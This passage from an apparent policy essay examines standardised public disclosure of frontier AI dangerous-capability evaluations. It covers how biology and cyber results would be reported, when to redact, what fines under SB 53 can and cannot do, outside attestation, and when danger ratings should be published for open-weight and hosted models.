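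An attacker would learn very little from either column. The cyber flaws already have patches, apart from the three that the company is keeping secret, and the biology column does not identify a dangerous organism or the steps where the model was useful. But other readers could see that the biology result is less certain, that the company skipped a test, that staff had less than a week to study the results, and that the outside reviewer disagreed with the rating.

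The biology column also shows why identical forms would not produce equally clear answers. If the true gain were 14 points, a study would need about 650 people in each group before the whole range was likely to lie above the danger line. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. Biology tests would therefore often end in "cannot rule out", which some readers would mistake for a finding of danger and others would take as reassurance.

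A company that had run no chemistry tests could quickly fill in the page for chemistry by stating that it had planned no tests, run none and assigned no rating. That would still be more informative than a joint rating for biology and chemistry based mostly on biology.

### Would common rules reveal too much?

Biosecurity specialists may object that a form designed for cyber would force companies to disclose details that are dangerous in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers, for example, let testers keep more private when a result is alarming. A sensible rule would require every company to address each item on the form but let it redact the contents if it gives a reason. In biology, the description of the danger and the sample task are most likely to need redaction. The rating should be the last item redacted, because omitting it only when the result is bad would restore the bias that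 the form is meant to remove.

Pages that are harmless individually could still be useful together, because an attacker could compare the pages for ten models and work out which one gave novices the most help. This is a real risk, though SecureBio already publishes such comparisons. An outside reviewer could check each new page against the earlier ones before publication.

### Can anyone check a bare rating?

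A one-word rating depends on the company's test and where the company sets the danger threshold, so two companies could publish the same rating for models with very different abilities. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to its strictest requirements. A fine is therefore unlikely to deter a company from describing a borderline result too favorably.

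Attestation helps most here, because a reviewer who has seen the full results can say whether the rating is fair. As a company publishes more ratings, readers also gain a track record to judge them by, which they lack for a company that publishes none. If a company repeatedly rates its models "below" and outside testers then find the ability soon after release, readers will learn to discount its ratings.

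### Could a warning draw attackers?

A published finding that a model is dangerous shows attackers which model to try. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies or add new safeguards to them. The rating for such a model should come out before release, while the developer can still withhold it.

For a model that runs only on the company's own computers, the rules could be partly based on coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The company would tell the government at once, strengthen its safeguards and publish the rating by a fixed deadline. Without a deadline, it could delay publication indefinitely while it improved the safeguards, and the public would assume the model was safe. Some attackers would still try a model because of its rating, but determined attackers can test a public model themselves. Hospitals,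 DNA suppliers and legislators mostly can't, so without a published warning they would be the last to learn of the danger.
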